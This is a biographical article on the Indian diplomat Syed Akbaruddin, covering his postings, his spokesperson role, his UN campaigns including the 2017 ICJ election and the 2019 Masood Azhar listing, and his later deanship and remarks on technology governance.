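# Syed Akbaruddin: Indian diplomat, UN ambassador and public policy dean

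## From the foreign service to the ministry's podium, 1985 to 2015

Syed Akbaruddin is a retired Indian diplomat from Hyderabad. He was the Indian foreign ministry's spokesperson from 2012 to 2015 and India's ambassador to the United Nations from 2016 to 2020. In June 2021 he became founding dean of the Kautilya School of Public Policy in his home city, and he has since written on international affairs and technology.

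Akbaruddin spent his whole career until 2020 in the Indian Foreign Service (IFS), India's career diplomatic corps. Recruits enter through a national civil-service examination, and colleagues identify them by their year of entry, so Akbaruddin belongs to the 1985 "batch". Officers change countries and subjects every few years, moving between missions abroad and desks at the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) in New Delhi. *Oral History* (Budhwar and Tayal, 2013), an interview with the retired ambassador Prem Budhwar, lists a fairly typical run of posts in Moscow, Hong Kong, Hanoi, Delhi, Hamburg (as consul general), Bonn and Moscow again. Budhwar then received his first ambassadorship, in Ethiopia, seventeen years after his first posting, while Akbaruddin waited about thirty years for his.

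### Cairo to New Delhi, 1985 to 2005

His first foreign post was Cairo, where he learned Arabic. The service assigns each recruit a foreign language and usually sends them to a mission where people speak it for their first posting. That language tends to influence their later postings. Akbaruddin next served at the embassy in Riyadh from 1988 to 1992, during Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War, and he later returned to Saudi Arabia to run a consulate.

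In between, he was introduced to multilateral diplomacy, which is negotiation among many states, usually inside an international organisation. *Shri Syed Akbaruddin*, a short biography from the Reserve Bank of India, lists him as First Secretary at India's UN mission in New York from 1995 to 1998. A diplomat in this mid-ranking post follows a set of subjects through the UN's committees, drafts positions and reports home. One of his subjects was reform of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for peace and security, on which India has long wanted a permanent seat.

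In 1997–98 he also sat on the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small expert group that reviews the Secretary-General's spending proposals line by line and recommends cuts or changes. The General Assembly makes the final decision, so the Reserve Bank's biography overstates in calling the committee the UN's "apex body". The committee is a good place to learn how the UN runs, since most political promises there eventually become requests for money or staff.

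He moved to Islamabad in 1998 as Counsellor, one rank up, at the Indian High Commission (the equivalent of an embassy between Commonwealth countries). India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May of that year. In 1999 their prime ministers signed the Lahore Declaration, a promise to settle disputes through talks, but within months the two armies were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Pakistan's army seized power that October. A counsellor reports on the host country's politics and keeps channels open when governments would rather close them, but does not make policy on such matters.

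Akbaruddin was Consul General in Jeddah from 2000 to 2004. The work differed from an embassy's because a consulate deals mostly with people rather than with a government. In Jeddah, these are Indian workers in western Saudi Arabia and pilgrims passing through on their way to Mecca. The Ministry of External Affairs' annual report for 2013–14 counted about 1.38 million passport and related services at Indian missions worldwide in 2013, of which three posts, Dubai, Riyadh and Jeddah, handled 39.4 per cent.

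Akbaruddin then spent a year at headquarters. *Is India doing enough at the United Nations in the New Century* (2016), the Watson Institute's announcement of a talk he gave at Brown University, lists him as director in the Foreign Secretary's office in 2004–05. The Foreign Secretary is the ministry's senior career official and ranks below the minister. The Ministry of External Affairs' *MEA Organogram* (2014) lists the Foreign Secretary's responsibilities as supervision of the whole ministry, plus Pakistan and other neighbours, the five permanent members of the Security Council, the UN, and external publicity, the division Akbaruddin would later run.

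### Vienna, 2006 to 2011

In 2006 he went to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear programmes. *New Permanent Representative of India Presents Credentials*, a United Nations notice from his arrival as ambassador in New York, describes him as an "international civil servant" who ran the agency's unit for external relations and policy coordination and was also a special assistant to its Director General. Some biographical sketches mistakenly call him India's representative to the agency.

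The two roles are easy to confuse. A representative takes instructions from his own capital and argues for them in the agency's meetings. An international civil servant answers to the head of the organisation, and the IAEA's statute forbids its staff to seek or receive instructions from any outside authority, including their own governments. The confusion probably comes from the term "on deputation". The Siasat Daily's *Akbaruddin next spokesperson of India's foreign office*, a news agency report from December 2011, uses it to describe his move to Vienna. In Indian administration, an officer on deputation is on loan to another organisation and works for it, but keeps his place in the home service and later returns. So although India sent Akbaruddin to Vienna, he did not represent it there.

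In 2008 Akbaruddin was working for the IAEA rather than representing India when Indian officials were negotiating an inspection agreement with the agency. The agreement was a condition of India's civil nuclear deal with the United States, and the IAEA's board approved the text that August.

### How the spokesperson's office works

The government named Akbaruddin to succeed Vishnu Prakash as the ministry's Official Spokesperson in December 2011, and he took over in January 2012. The spokesperson also heads the External Publicity and Public Diplomacy Division, which sets up media centres on the prime minister's foreign trips, arranges interviews, and looks after foreign correspondents in India. In 2013–14, by the ministry's count, the division issued 255 press releases, 62 media advisories and 26 joint statements, and held 87 briefings.

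A spokesperson rarely writes what he says at those briefings. The desk that handles a country or subject supplies a line, senior officials clear it, and the spokesperson's skill lies in keeping to it under questioning without sounding mechanical. At bigger events he acts more like a chairman. The High Commission of India, Ottawa's *Transcript of Media Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister's forthcoming visits* (2015) shows Akbaruddin welcoming the press, introducing the Foreign Secretary and two colleagues, and explaining who would speak on what before any questions were asked. The office also gives background briefings, where officials explain the government's thinking.

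Akbaruddin allowed each reporter one question at briefings and would not answer speculation. Business Standard's *Mean mode*, a diary item from August 2014, describes a journalist trying to ask two. Akbaruddin replied that somebody else could ask the second, and somebody else did. When a voice called out that he was being mean, he said, "Yes, I am lean and mean." Manish Chand, a journalist on the beat, described his method in India Writes Network's *Akbar nama art of truth telling spinning and much else* as hard facts "with a bit of spinning", and noted that he tended to treat awkward questions as above his pay grade. Chand admired Akbaruddin and had reason to, since he could ring him at nine in the morning and again at nine at night. Being available was part of the spokesman's job, and other reporters noticed it too.

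Akbaruddin also had little competition as a government spokesperson. Rajeev Sharma (2014) pointed out in *Syed Akbaruddin*, a Firstpost column, that no other Indian ministry had a spokesperson who briefed regularly and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had no spokesperson at all. According to Sharma, Akbaruddin declined a job offer from Modi, mainly because he had never been an ambassador and was about six years from retirement.

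### Social media

The Ministry of External Affairs was already on Twitter when Akbaruddin became its spokesperson, though he often gets credit for taking it there. The ministry's *MEA's Digital Diplomacy Footprint* dates its @IndianDiplomacy account to 2010 and the spokesperson's @MEAIndia account to 2011. *S. Jaishankar*, a survey of Indian diplomats online published by India's World, recounts that Nirupama Rao, then Foreign Secretary, had used Twitter to answer families during the 2011 evacuation of Indians from Libya.

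He made it routine. Under him the division opened a Facebook page in 2012, streamed press events on YouTube, and launched a phone app in July 2013 that also carried passport and visa information. (The ministry's later history puts the launch in June, but its annual report for that year dates it to 29 July and names the official who launched it.) The division also began issuing press releases in Assamese, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, which mattered to reporters who did not work in English or Hindi. By December 2014 more than 70 Indian missions were active on Facebook and nearly 20 used Twitter regularly, according to Deccan Herald's *Diplomacysocialmedia MEA tops charts*. Meanwhile, the division's allocation fell from 356 million rupees in 2011–12 to 281 million in 2013–14, according to figures given to the Parliament of India.

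@MEAIndia had just over 140,000 followers in October 2014, 198,000 that December, and 313,000 when Akbaruddin left in April 2015. This fast growth came after Modi took office in May 2014, and Akbaruddin did not take credit for it. He told the news agency IANS, in Darpan's *India's Foreign Policy A Big Draw On Social Media* (2014), that social media interest had risen 400 per cent under the new government and that posts about the prime minister drew people with no interest in foreign policy. Modi's popularity most likely explains much of the rise.

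In a 2021 article quoted in India's World, Akbaruddin argued that social media, where style could beat substance, required diplomats to rethink habits such as quiet diplomacy and the considered response. He called public diplomacy on social media "a premium skill".

### Snowden, Iraq and Pakistan

An early example of the new habit came on 2 July 2013, when Akbaruddin used Twitter to confirm and then reject an asylum request from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who had leaked details of American surveillance. Snowden, then in Moscow, had applied to India two days earlier. After "careful examination", Akbaruddin wrote, "we see no reason to accede to the Snowden request", as Reuters reported in The Star's *India says sees no reason to accept Snowden's asylum request* (2013). He gave no further explanation. The foreign minister, Salman Khurshid, said in Brunei that India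 was "not an open house for asylums", according to the Star Tribune's *India rejects NSA leaker Edward Snowden's request for political asylum* (2013). Khurshid also defended the American surveillance programme that day, which is a better guide to the government's thinking than either tweet.

On 18 June 2014, after Islamic State fighters had taken Mosul, Akbaruddin announced that 40 Indian construction workers had been kidnapped there, with no ransom demand and no word on who held them, VOA reported. He soon added that Iraqi officials knew where the men were, but he would not share the location. "There is no safety in captivity," he said, according to India Writes Network's *Iraqi government knows location of kidnapped Indians*.

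Forty-six nurses from Kerala were trapped in a hospital in Tikrit. On 1 July Akbaruddin promised "we will extricate them" and asked the media not to contact them, according to Shreerupa Mitra-Jha (2014), in *Bombing in Saddam home town in Tikrit; Indian nurses stuck*. The Dailymotion news video *MEA evasive on status of Indian nurses* contrasted his assurance that they were unharmed with an Amnesty International statement that militants had taken over the hospital. He declined to confirm the takeover.

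Two days later armed men moved the nurses, and reports of Akbaruddin's briefing conflicted. A Reuters report in the Jordan Times, *Some 50 Indian nurses taken from hospital in Iraqi ISIL stronghold* (2014), quoted him as saying they were not going "of their own free will". The South China Morning Post's *46 Indian nurses kidnapped from Tikrit hospital* quoted a more guarded answer: "In zones of conflict there is no free will." The Daily Star's *Indian nurses trapped in Tikrit moved* (2014) carried the BBC's account that they had agreed to move for their own safety. Akbaruddin may well have wanted his answer to be ambiguous to protect the hostages.

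The nurses were freed on 4 July. "It is hope that has triumphed," Akbaruddin told reporters, according to India Writes Network. One of the men in Mosul escaped and said the militants had shot the others that June. The government did not accept his account, and did not tell Parliament that the remaining 39 were dead until March 2018, long after Akbaruddin had stopped being spokesman. He had been passing on what the Iraqi government told India, and could vouch for little of it himself.

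In the third case, the announcement was itself the policy. On 18 August 2014 India called off talks between its Foreign Secretary and Pakistan's, due a week later in Islamabad, because Pakistan's High Commissioner had been meeting leaders of the Hurriyat, an alliance of Kashmiri separatist parties. According to the statement printed in Outlook India's *Foreign Secretary's visit to Islamabad stands cancelled* (2014), the meetings undermined "the constructive diplomatic engagement initiated by Prime Minister Modi". The statement added that "it is felt" the visit would serve no useful purpose, without specifying by whom, as is typical of officially cleared wording.

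Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Reaction to Cancellation of FS Level Talks by India* (2014) that such meetings were a longstanding practice before talks and that the decision was a setback. Aditi Phadnis reported in *Amid Hurriyat overtures* (2014) that Kashmiri politicians also denounced the decision. Neelam Deo, a former diplomat who directed the think tank Gateway House, blamed Pakistan and called its invitation to the separatists "unnecessary and provocative". A Pakistani commentary quoted in India Writes Network's *Pakistani media upset over India's decision to cancel talks* complained that Islamabad had "lost the media narrative" to a rush of Indian press releases, tweets and Facebook posts. That complaint was about the speed of India's publicity and did not address whether cancelling was wise.

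### The India-Africa Forum Summit

Akbaruddin handed over to Vikas Swarup, the diplomat whose novel became the film *Slumdog Millionaire*, on 18 April 2015. DNA's *Syed Akbaruddin bids adieu, novelist Vikas Swarup takes over as the MEA* (2015) reported that the Twitter account stayed with the office and changed names. Akbaruddin rose to Additional Secretary and became Chief Coordinator of the third India-Africa Forum Summit, which the government had postponed from December 2014 because of the Ebola outbreak, according to Business Insider.

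India had held two of these summits before, in New Delhi in 2008 and Addis Ababa in 2011, with a selected group of African states. This time it invited all 54. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Media Briefing on 3rd India-Africa Forum Summit*, from the opening day, 26 October 2015, illustrates the chief coordinator's work. So many leaders were coming that only those of the Indian prime minister's rank or higher could address the main session, and foreign ministers leading delegations had to speak at their own meeting two days earlier. The programme for about 20 leaders' spouses included cookery, handloom fashion and a meeting with rural African women who had trained in India as solar technicians.

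Akbaruddin answered reporters in his new job much as he had at the ministry's podium. When one asked about a newspaper story that India would offer $15 billion in cheap credit, he replied, "Speculation is not the basis for decision making," and added that anyone who had the right figure would be shouting it. Modi announced $10 billion three days later. When another journalist complained that Indian media ignored Africa, Akbaruddin agreed entirely and suggested that the media examine their own conduct.

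He was just as careful about attendance, promising only that every invited country would be represented. Business Standard's *Summit an effort to bring India closer to Africa* had forecast more than 50 heads of state and government, but 41 leaders came, according to narendramodi.in's *India Africa Forum Summit*. Modi and his foreign minister held 31 bilateral meetings in a single day, and the summit adopted a political declaration and a framework for cooperation. As coordinator, Akbaruddin was responsible for getting everyone to the summit and giving them time to speak, while Navtej Sarna, the senior official for Africa, led the Indian side in negotiating the texts.

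One question that afternoon was about the Security Council, where both India and Africa want permanent seats. Akbaruddin said he had been handling the subject at the UN since 1995, before many of those present were journalists, and hoped to return to it in two months. The government had first meant to send him to the UN's Geneva office, according to The Siasat Daily's *Syed Akbaruddin named India's permanent representative to UN*. In November the government confirmed that he was going to New York.

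## India's ambassador to the United Nations, 2016 to 2020

Akbaruddin presented his credentials to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon on 25 January 2016. He retired on 30 April 2020, early in the pandemic, and said goodbye to Ban's successor, António Guterres, with a namaste on a video call, as India Writes Network reported.

His title was Permanent Representative, the UN's term for an ambassador who heads a country's mission there. Permanent representatives speak and vote for their governments in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. They also negotiate texts, report home, and lobby other ambassadors for what their countries want. Their governments decide the policy, though ambassadors from smaller countries often have some latitude.

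India had no seat on the Security Council during his term. It had last served in 2011–12 and returned in 2021, so Akbaruddin had to work through Council members to influence its decisions. India made no progress toward the permanent seat it wants, although he kept arguing for UN reform, including in an October 2017 speech that also dealt with technology. In the Brookings Institution podcast *India-China dynamics in multilateral and minilateral organizations* (2023), he said that middle-sized countries such as Italy, Argentina and Pakistan had once led the opposition to enlarging the Council, but that China now blocked every attempt. He also said that American presidents had endorsed India's claim to a permanent seat, but that in more than thirty years he had never heard an American diplomat repeat the endorsement at the UN.

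His reputation rests on an election, a sanctions listing and a closed meeting about Kashmir.

### The International Court of Justice election, 2017

The International Court of Justice in The Hague settles legal disputes between states. Its fifteen judges serve nine-year terms, and the UN fills five of the seats every three years. The General Assembly and the Security Council vote at the same time but separately, by secret ballot. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which is 97 votes in the Assembly and eight in the Council. The Council's permanent members have no veto in this election.

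They did have an unwritten understanding. Sievers and Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on the Council's procedure, explain in *2017 ICJ election upends the status quo* (2018) that each of the five had almost always had a judge on the court (China went without one from 1967 to 1985) and that the other seats followed a regional pattern.

India's judge on the International Court of Justice was Dalveer Bhandari, formerly of India's Supreme Court, whose term ran until February 2018. Akbaruddin described Bhandari's re-election in a 2021 book, *India vs UK*, drawing on a diary he kept in New York. Six weeks after Akbaruddin started the job, a West African ambassador warned him that Nawaf Salam, Lebanon's ambassador, was already campaigning for a seat on the court. The Indian mission wrote to the foreign ministry about this in March 2016 and got no answer for over a year, according to *Syed Akbaruddin's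 book narrates how India pipped UK in election*, a review by the retired diplomat Vivek Katju.

New Delhi became interested in standing for the court in the spring of 2017. Akbaruddin pointed out the difficulties, and the foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, supported him. India had won a seat on the International Law Commission the previous November and was also seeking one on the law of the sea tribunal. If it stood for the court as well, it would be the only country to contest elections to all three bodies within a year, he wrote in a passage quoted by Asian Lite (2021).

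The government changed its mind because of the case of Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian national whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death for spying. In May 2017 India took the case to the International Court of Justice in The Hague, and having an Indian judge there suddenly seemed important. S. Jaishankar, then Foreign Secretary, called Akbaruddin to Delhi and told him to "come with a plan and not as a plaintiff", words that became the title of a published extract from the book. New Delhi therefore made the decision to run, against Akbaruddin's first advice.

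By then many states had promised their votes to others. According to the international lawyer Aman Kumar in *How India won an improbable election at the International Court of Justice*, India also had no embassy in 75 UN member states, so its mission in New York must have done much of the lobbying. Lobbying improved Bhandari's position, but Akbaruddin had no clear strategy until a Caribbean diplomat advised him to concentrate on the Assembly. The diplomat cited an earlier candidate who had trailed in the Council and won anyway. That candidate may have been Patrick Robinson of Jamaica, who was elected in 2014 after Argentina withdrew its candidate from a similar deadlock.

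Six candidates stood for the five seats. Each elector could vote for five candidates, so all six could win a majority, and at first all six did. Each body then had to keep voting until exactly five had a majority. Two United Nations notices, *General Assembly, Security Council Elect Four Judges to International Court of Justice* and *Security Council, General Assembly, Elect Four Judges to International Court of Justice*, give the ballots of 9 November. The table shows the votes for Bhandari and Britain's judge, Christopher Greenwood.

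| Ballot (2017) | Assembly: Bhandari | Assembly: Greenwood | Council: Bhandari | Council: Greenwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November, six candidates, first | 149 | 147 | 11 | 14 |
| Second | 141 | 137 | 10 | 14 |
| Third | 120 | 109 | 9 | 13 |
| Fourth | 121 | 102 | 7 | 12 |
| Fifth (Assembly only) | 118 | 96 | – | – |
| 9 November, run-off | 115 | 76 | 6 | 9 |
| 13 November, first | 110 | 79 | 5 | 9 |
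| Second | 113 | 76 | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 111 | 79 | 5 | 9 |
| Fourth | 118 | 72 | 5 | 9 |
| Fifth | 121 | 68 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 November | 183 | withdrawn | 15 | withdrawn |

Greenwood received 96 votes in the Assembly's fifth ballot and Bhandari received seven in the Council's fourth, each one short of a majority. The other four candidates had majorities in both bodies and took their seats, leaving India and Britain to contest the fifth seat. Sievers and Daws write that Greenwood's Council vote fell to eight on 13 November, but the United Nations' *8098th meeting* (2017), the official record of that day's last Council ballot, lists nine votes for him.

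Britain had one procedural option left. Under Article 12 of the court's statute, once three meetings have failed to fill a seat, either body can call for a joint conference of six people, three from each. The conference picks a name by majority vote, and both bodies must then accept it. If the conference cannot agree, the judges already elected choose.

No one had used the procedure to elect a judge to this court. It had been used once for the court's predecessor, to elect a deputy judge in 1921, and the conference chose a Norwegian over both leading candidates.

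According to Kumar's summary, Akbaruddin says the procedure would have let the Council decide. That overstates the Council's power, since its three members out of six would not have been a majority and the Assembly could still have refused the name. But India had good reason to resist, because a request from the Council alone would have stopped the voting in the Assembly while Bhandari was gaining.

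Britain never made the request. It would have needed nine votes in the Council. Greenwood had exactly nine, but some of the members who backed him in a secret ballot would probably not have supported a step that much of the Assembly resented. Lord Ahmad, the British minister for the UN, told a parliamentary inquiry that soundings among the permanent members had suggested others would not support it. His evidence appears in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The UK's Influence in the UN* (2018).

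According to Katju, Britain also offered India a compromise. India's leaders turned it down, relying on Akbaruddin's advice that support in the Assembly would be enough. This is the clearest case in the campaign of his own judgement affecting the result.

On 20 November the Assembly's president read out a British letter withdrawing Greenwood. Britain wrote that more voting was unlikely to break the deadlock and that it had borne in mind its close relationship with India. It still called the election "an ideal opportunity" to have used the joint conference. The United Nations' *57th plenary meeting* (2017) records that Bhandari then won 183 votes, with ten abstentions. The court had no British judge for the first time since its creation in 1946.

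British witnesses spoke more about what had happened to their own campaign than about India's. Lord Ahmad said Britain had about 170 pledges before the voting and received 147 votes. It went into the run-off with 140 or 150 pledges and never got more than 79 votes. Lord Hannay, Britain's ambassador to the UN in the early 1990s, told the Foreign Affairs Committee's earlier session, *The UK's Influence in the UN* (2017), that he used to discount promises of support by a third. Even with that discount, Britain should have had more than 90 votes in the run-off. Lord Ahmad thought many countries believed their pledges applied only to the first round.

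Sir John Sawers, who held the same post from 2007 to 2009, said that in probably more than a hundred member states, the government effectively follows its ambassador's recommendation on such votes. This favours Akbaruddin, because an ambassador who is good at persuading other ambassadors can sway a large part of the Assembly, especially when successive ballots leave little time to consult governments.

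But Sawers also thought that the Assembly tends to back whoever is ahead, that the Council's poor record had reduced respect for its permanent members, and that Brexit had damaged Britain's standing. Resentment of the permanent members cannot be the whole explanation, because the French judge won the most votes of the six candidates in the final Assembly ballot. Hannay suspected that other countries had become less afraid of offending Britain.

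The MP Ian Murray presented the committee's findings in the House of Commons debate *International Court of Justice* (2018). He called the loss a "bitterly disappointing diplomatic failure" and complained that the Foreign Office seemed uninterested in its causes. Lord Ahmad had admitted that no country had told him why it switched. Because the ballot was also secret, nobody can say how many votes Akbaruddin's lobbying won.

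Akbaruddin did not lobby alone. Katju credits Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Swaraj with leading the campaign politically, and Jaishankar with leading it professionally. Akbaruddin told The Hindu that India had "political clout" and put in more effort, and said he wrote the book partly because of the many young officers who had worked on the campaign. He wrote that what counted in India's earlier win at the International Law Commission was "how much India matters to the UN membership". Kumar objects that this makes the candidate's legal knowledge sound unimportant, and also notes that Akbaruddin never explains how the press coverage he sought turned into votes.

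Luck also played a part. Sievers and Daws write that Bhandari had looked set for an easy re-election until Salam's name appeared on the list that July. Lord Ahmad, by contrast, saw India as the late entrant in a race that would otherwise have been uncontested. Either way, a permanent member's seat was at risk only because there was a sixth candidate, which India had not planned.

### The listing of Masood Azhar, 2019

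Masood Azhar founded Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, soon after India released him from prison in December 1999 in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. The UN put the group on its al-Qaeda sanctions list in 2001 but did not list Azhar. Every country must freeze the assets of anyone on the list, refuse them entry and keep weapons from them.

Any member state can propose a name. The proposal goes to a committee of all fifteen Council members, usually called the 1267 committee after the resolution that created it. The committee meets in private and decides by consensus. If no member objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list. A single member can object outright or place a "hold", which delays the decision for six months and can be extended by up to three more. The member doesn't have to explain its decision publicly. Each of the fifteen members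 therefore has something close to a veto, and using it is much less embarrassing than using a real one.

India proposed UN sanctions on Masood Azhar in 2009, after the Mumbai attacks, and again in 2016, after an attack on its air base at Pathankot. The United States, Britain and France took up the case in 2017. China blocked the sanctions each time. Akbaruddin told the Brookings Institution that Chinese diplomats would ask why India and Pakistan did not agree on the matter first. "If we had wanted to agree and work it out", he said, India would have had no need to come to the UN. He also recalled hearing Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, ask who Azhar was.

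On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. The same three Western powers proposed Azhar again, and on 13 March China placed another hold.

This time the sponsors acted before the hold expired. Later that month the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have put the listing to the full Council, where China could have blocked it only by voting against it in public. The sponsors also revised their case. China lifted its hold on 1 May, saying it had studied the revised materials and had no objection, and Azhar went on the list that day.

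The published reasons for listing Masood Azhar cover his support for al-Qaeda and his role in Jaish-e-Mohammed, but do not mention Pulwama. Pakistan said it could accept the decision because the sponsors had removed the references to Pulwama and Kashmir, which it called political. The wording was also acceptable to China, and India got the listing it had wanted for a decade.

There is little public evidence for the "pivotal role" that India Writes Network credits to Akbaruddin, though he may have played one. India was not on the committee, and it was the United States that threatened an open vote. An ambassador in his position could supply evidence, keep the sponsors interested and sound out the Chinese mission, but very little of that work becomes public. The Pulwama attack also gave the sponsors a reason to press harder than they had in 2017.

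Akbaruddin's own account is more modest than his admirers'. "Big, small, all join together," he wrote on Twitter that day, thanking everyone for their support. In the Brookings podcast he said India had succeeded on the fourth attempt "with the help of others" and at a heavy diplomatic price. (He put the effort at fifteen years, although only ten had passed since the first proposal.)

### Kashmir in closed session, 2019

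On 5 August 2019 India revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, its only Muslim-majority state, and announced that it would split the state into two territories under central control. It also cut phone and internet connections there and detained local politicians. Pakistan, which claims Kashmir, asked the Security Council to meet. Like India, Pakistan had no seat on the Council, so China requested closed consultations, which the Council held on 16 August.

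Closed consultations are the Council's least formal kind of meeting. The fifteen members talk in a side room, with no official record, and take no decisions. Other countries do not attend, so neither Akbaruddin nor Pakistan's ambassador, Maleeha Lodhi, was present. Members can issue a press statement afterwards if all fifteen agree on the wording, but this time they did not issue one.

The three ambassadors then spoke to reporters in turn about the meeting. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said members were seriously concerned about the situation and thought both sides should avoid unilateral action. Lodhi said the voice of the Kashmiri people had been heard at the UN and the meeting proved that the dispute was international. Akbaruddin replied that the constitutional change was entirely India's internal affair, and that two countries were trying to pass off their national statements as the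 will of the international community.

Zhang and Lodhi had left without taking questions, but Akbaruddin took several, including from Pakistani journalists. When one asked when India would begin a dialogue with Pakistan, he walked over and shook hands with three of them. He said India had already extended its hand by standing by the Simla Agreement of 1972, in which the two countries agreed to settle their differences between themselves. Talks could start, he said, when terrorism stopped. As he had when he was spokesman from 2012 to 2015, he gave the approved position in a memorable way, and Indian television replayed the handshakes for days.

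China did not get the statement it wanted, and Akbaruddin later said of its attempt in the Brookings podcast that "it tried and it failed". But China and Pakistan had also wanted the Council to discuss Kashmir, and it did. Akbaruddin said China had not tried this since 1971, and that he had never before heard it present itself as a champion of human rights.

The Council issued no statement because some members would not agree to one. Russia's deputy ambassador had told reporters on his way in that Moscow wanted India and Pakistan to deal with the matter bilaterally. Indian diplomats had been arguing for this in New York and foreign capitals since 5 August. Jaishankar, by then foreign minister, had visited Beijing only days earlier but did not persuade China to drop the meeting. India Writes Network praises Akbaruddin for having "astutely countered" the Chinese campaign. He certainly handled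 the press conference well, but it took place after the Council had finished. China raised Kashmir again in January 2020, and those consultations also ended without a statement.

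## The deanship in Hyderabad and the path to writing on AI

Akbaruddin returned to Hyderabad after he retired. He had grown up there and studied political science at the University of Hyderabad from 1980 to 1982, earning a master's degree. In 1985 he was eager to leave the city. In *No Questions about Hyderabad*, a 2021 essay, he compared himself to Rip Van Winkle, finding expressways where he remembered dusty lanes.

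He joined the Kautilya School of Public Policy as dean on 1 June 2021, according to a news agency report in LatestLY. He said in a message that The Hindu printed that he hoped to help students understand "the processes, programs and politics of public policies in a globalized world".

### The Kautilya School

The school is part of GITAM, a private university, and its campus is at Rudraram, outside Hyderabad. It is named after Kautilya, to whom the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, is attributed. Kautilya School of Public Policy's *Founding Team* lists M. Sri Bharat, GITAM's president and a member of parliament, alongside the co-founder Prateek Kanwal. *The Kautilya School of Public Policy (Kautilya)*, a profile on the National Maritime Foundation's website, dates the school to 2020 and describes it as one of the few in India with a full-time, two-year master's degree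 in public policy. The school also offers a doctorate. Its first class graduated in 2023, so Akbaruddin must have arrived shortly before those students did.

A public policy degree mixes economics, statistics, law and politics, and trains people to design government programmes and judge whether they work. The master's at the Kautilya School of Public Policy takes six terms. Students complete at least 24 courses, an internship and a capstone (an independent research project), according to the school's *Kautilya MPP Admission Process*.

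Kautilya School of Public Policy's *Core Courses* describes twelve courses, including microeconomics, the Indian constitution and academic writing. In one, students learn Python and build a data dashboard on a government housing scheme. In another, senior civil servants teach them how rural development, health and education policies work in practice, partly through visits to communities. The course on India's foreign policy is the closest to the dean's career. None of the twelve deals mainly with technology, but "Technology & Society" is one of five tracks the school offers.

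Recruiters listed on the Kautilya School of Public Policy's 2026 admissions page include the accountancy firm KPMG, the payments company Paytm and the political consultancy I-PAC. The school's degree is not a route into the foreign service. The page advertises a top salary of 4.1 million rupees a year for the class of 2023, and an average of about 2.06 million for the best-paid quarter of the class of 2024. It does not give a median, so applicants cannot tell what a typical graduate earns.

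It is hard to say how much of this is Akbaruddin's work, because the founders and the university also shape a new school. One advisory board member, Navtej Sarna, is easier to link to him, having led India's negotiators at the Africa summit that Akbaruddin coordinated in 2015. Some of the school's other connections probably came through other people. The chief guest at the first graduation was N. Chandrababu Naidu, president of the Telugu Desam Party, to which Sri Bharat also belongs.

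Akbaruddin's 2021 essay is the best guide to how he wanted the school to teach. It is about the "Hyderabad Question", a dispute over the former princely state that reached the Security Council in September 1948, as India was taking over the state. The Council last discussed it in May 1949, but it was still number 54 on the Council's list in January 2021 because one country, by which he plainly means Pakistan, writes every year to keep it there. Akbaruddin promised to show students how "ground realities change, but practice takes time to follow", and how theory takes even longer.

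He was almost certainly still dean in late 2026. The school lists him as dean among its staff, and so does Kautilya School of Public Policy's *Blogs*, which has posts up to 5 November 2026, though the title appears there beside an old essay of his. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, also describes him in the present tense as founding dean. According to Times of Oman's *Former diplomat Syed Akbaruddin appointed to RBI central board* (2026), the Indian government appointed him to the bank's Central Board for four years from August 2026. The board supervises the bank's affairs but does not set interest rates. The seat is part-time, so he can hold it while running the school.

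### The 2017 speech

Akbaruddin had complained about slow-moving institutions before he became dean, and in 2017 his main example was technology. On 3 October that year, the General Assembly debated António Guterres's first annual report as Secretary-General. The United Nations' *28th plenary meeting* (2017), the verbatim record, shows that none of the seven ambassadors who spoke before Akbaruddin mentioned AI. Jamaica's ambassador, who spoke later, noted that Guterres's report had already raised concerns about AI, so Akbaruddin did not introduce the subject.

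Akbaruddin began by saying that wars, refugee movements, climate change and new technology had increased the need for countries to work together, but that they did not trust one another and the spirit of partnership was "muted at best". He welcomed Guterres's reforms, including an office for counter-terrorism, more women in senior posts and more authority for managers in the field, but questioned whether such reforms went deep enough.

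He said there was a growing gap between what technology allows and "what the current system of multilateral cooperation is prepared to address". He asked whether the reforms would make the UN "fit for purpose" given the "furious pace" of advances in AI, synthetic biology (the redesign of living things), geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), directed-energy systems such as lasers, and additive manufacturing (3D printing). He did not answer, but he clearly thought the reforms would not do so.

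He then turned to the spaces that every country relies on but none controls. He said the oceans and outer space were becoming "congested and contested", with more than 22,000 man-made objects in orbit. He also named cyberspace as an area where "we remain out of our depth in multilateral terms". Cyberspace does not fit this group neatly, since its cables and servers are mostly on national territory.

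Akbaruddin's last argument was against delay. Guterres had described a world in pieces, and Akbaruddin replied that "piecemeal changes" would bring "global governance in pieces too". He warned that if governments waited for "dramatic crises" to force them to act, the UN would lose relevance and multilateral cooperation would lose legitimacy.

This was a good diagnosis, but he did not propose a body, a treaty or even a meeting for any of the five technologies. He was also speaking for India, which wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council. His attack on a "creaking and crumbling" post-war order suited that aim, although he never mentioned the Council.

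The UN now has a forum for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. This only partly answers the 2017 question, because both bodies can inform governments but not bind them, and neither covers military uses.

### Cyberspace and connectivity, 2020 to 2023

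For several years after the speech, Akbaruddin's writing on technology was about cyberspace rather than AI. The Hindu published his column "A Quest for Order Amid Cyber Insecurity" on 30 July 2020, three months after he retired. The column is better evidence of a personal interest than the speech, because he wrote it by choice and gave the speech on India's behalf.

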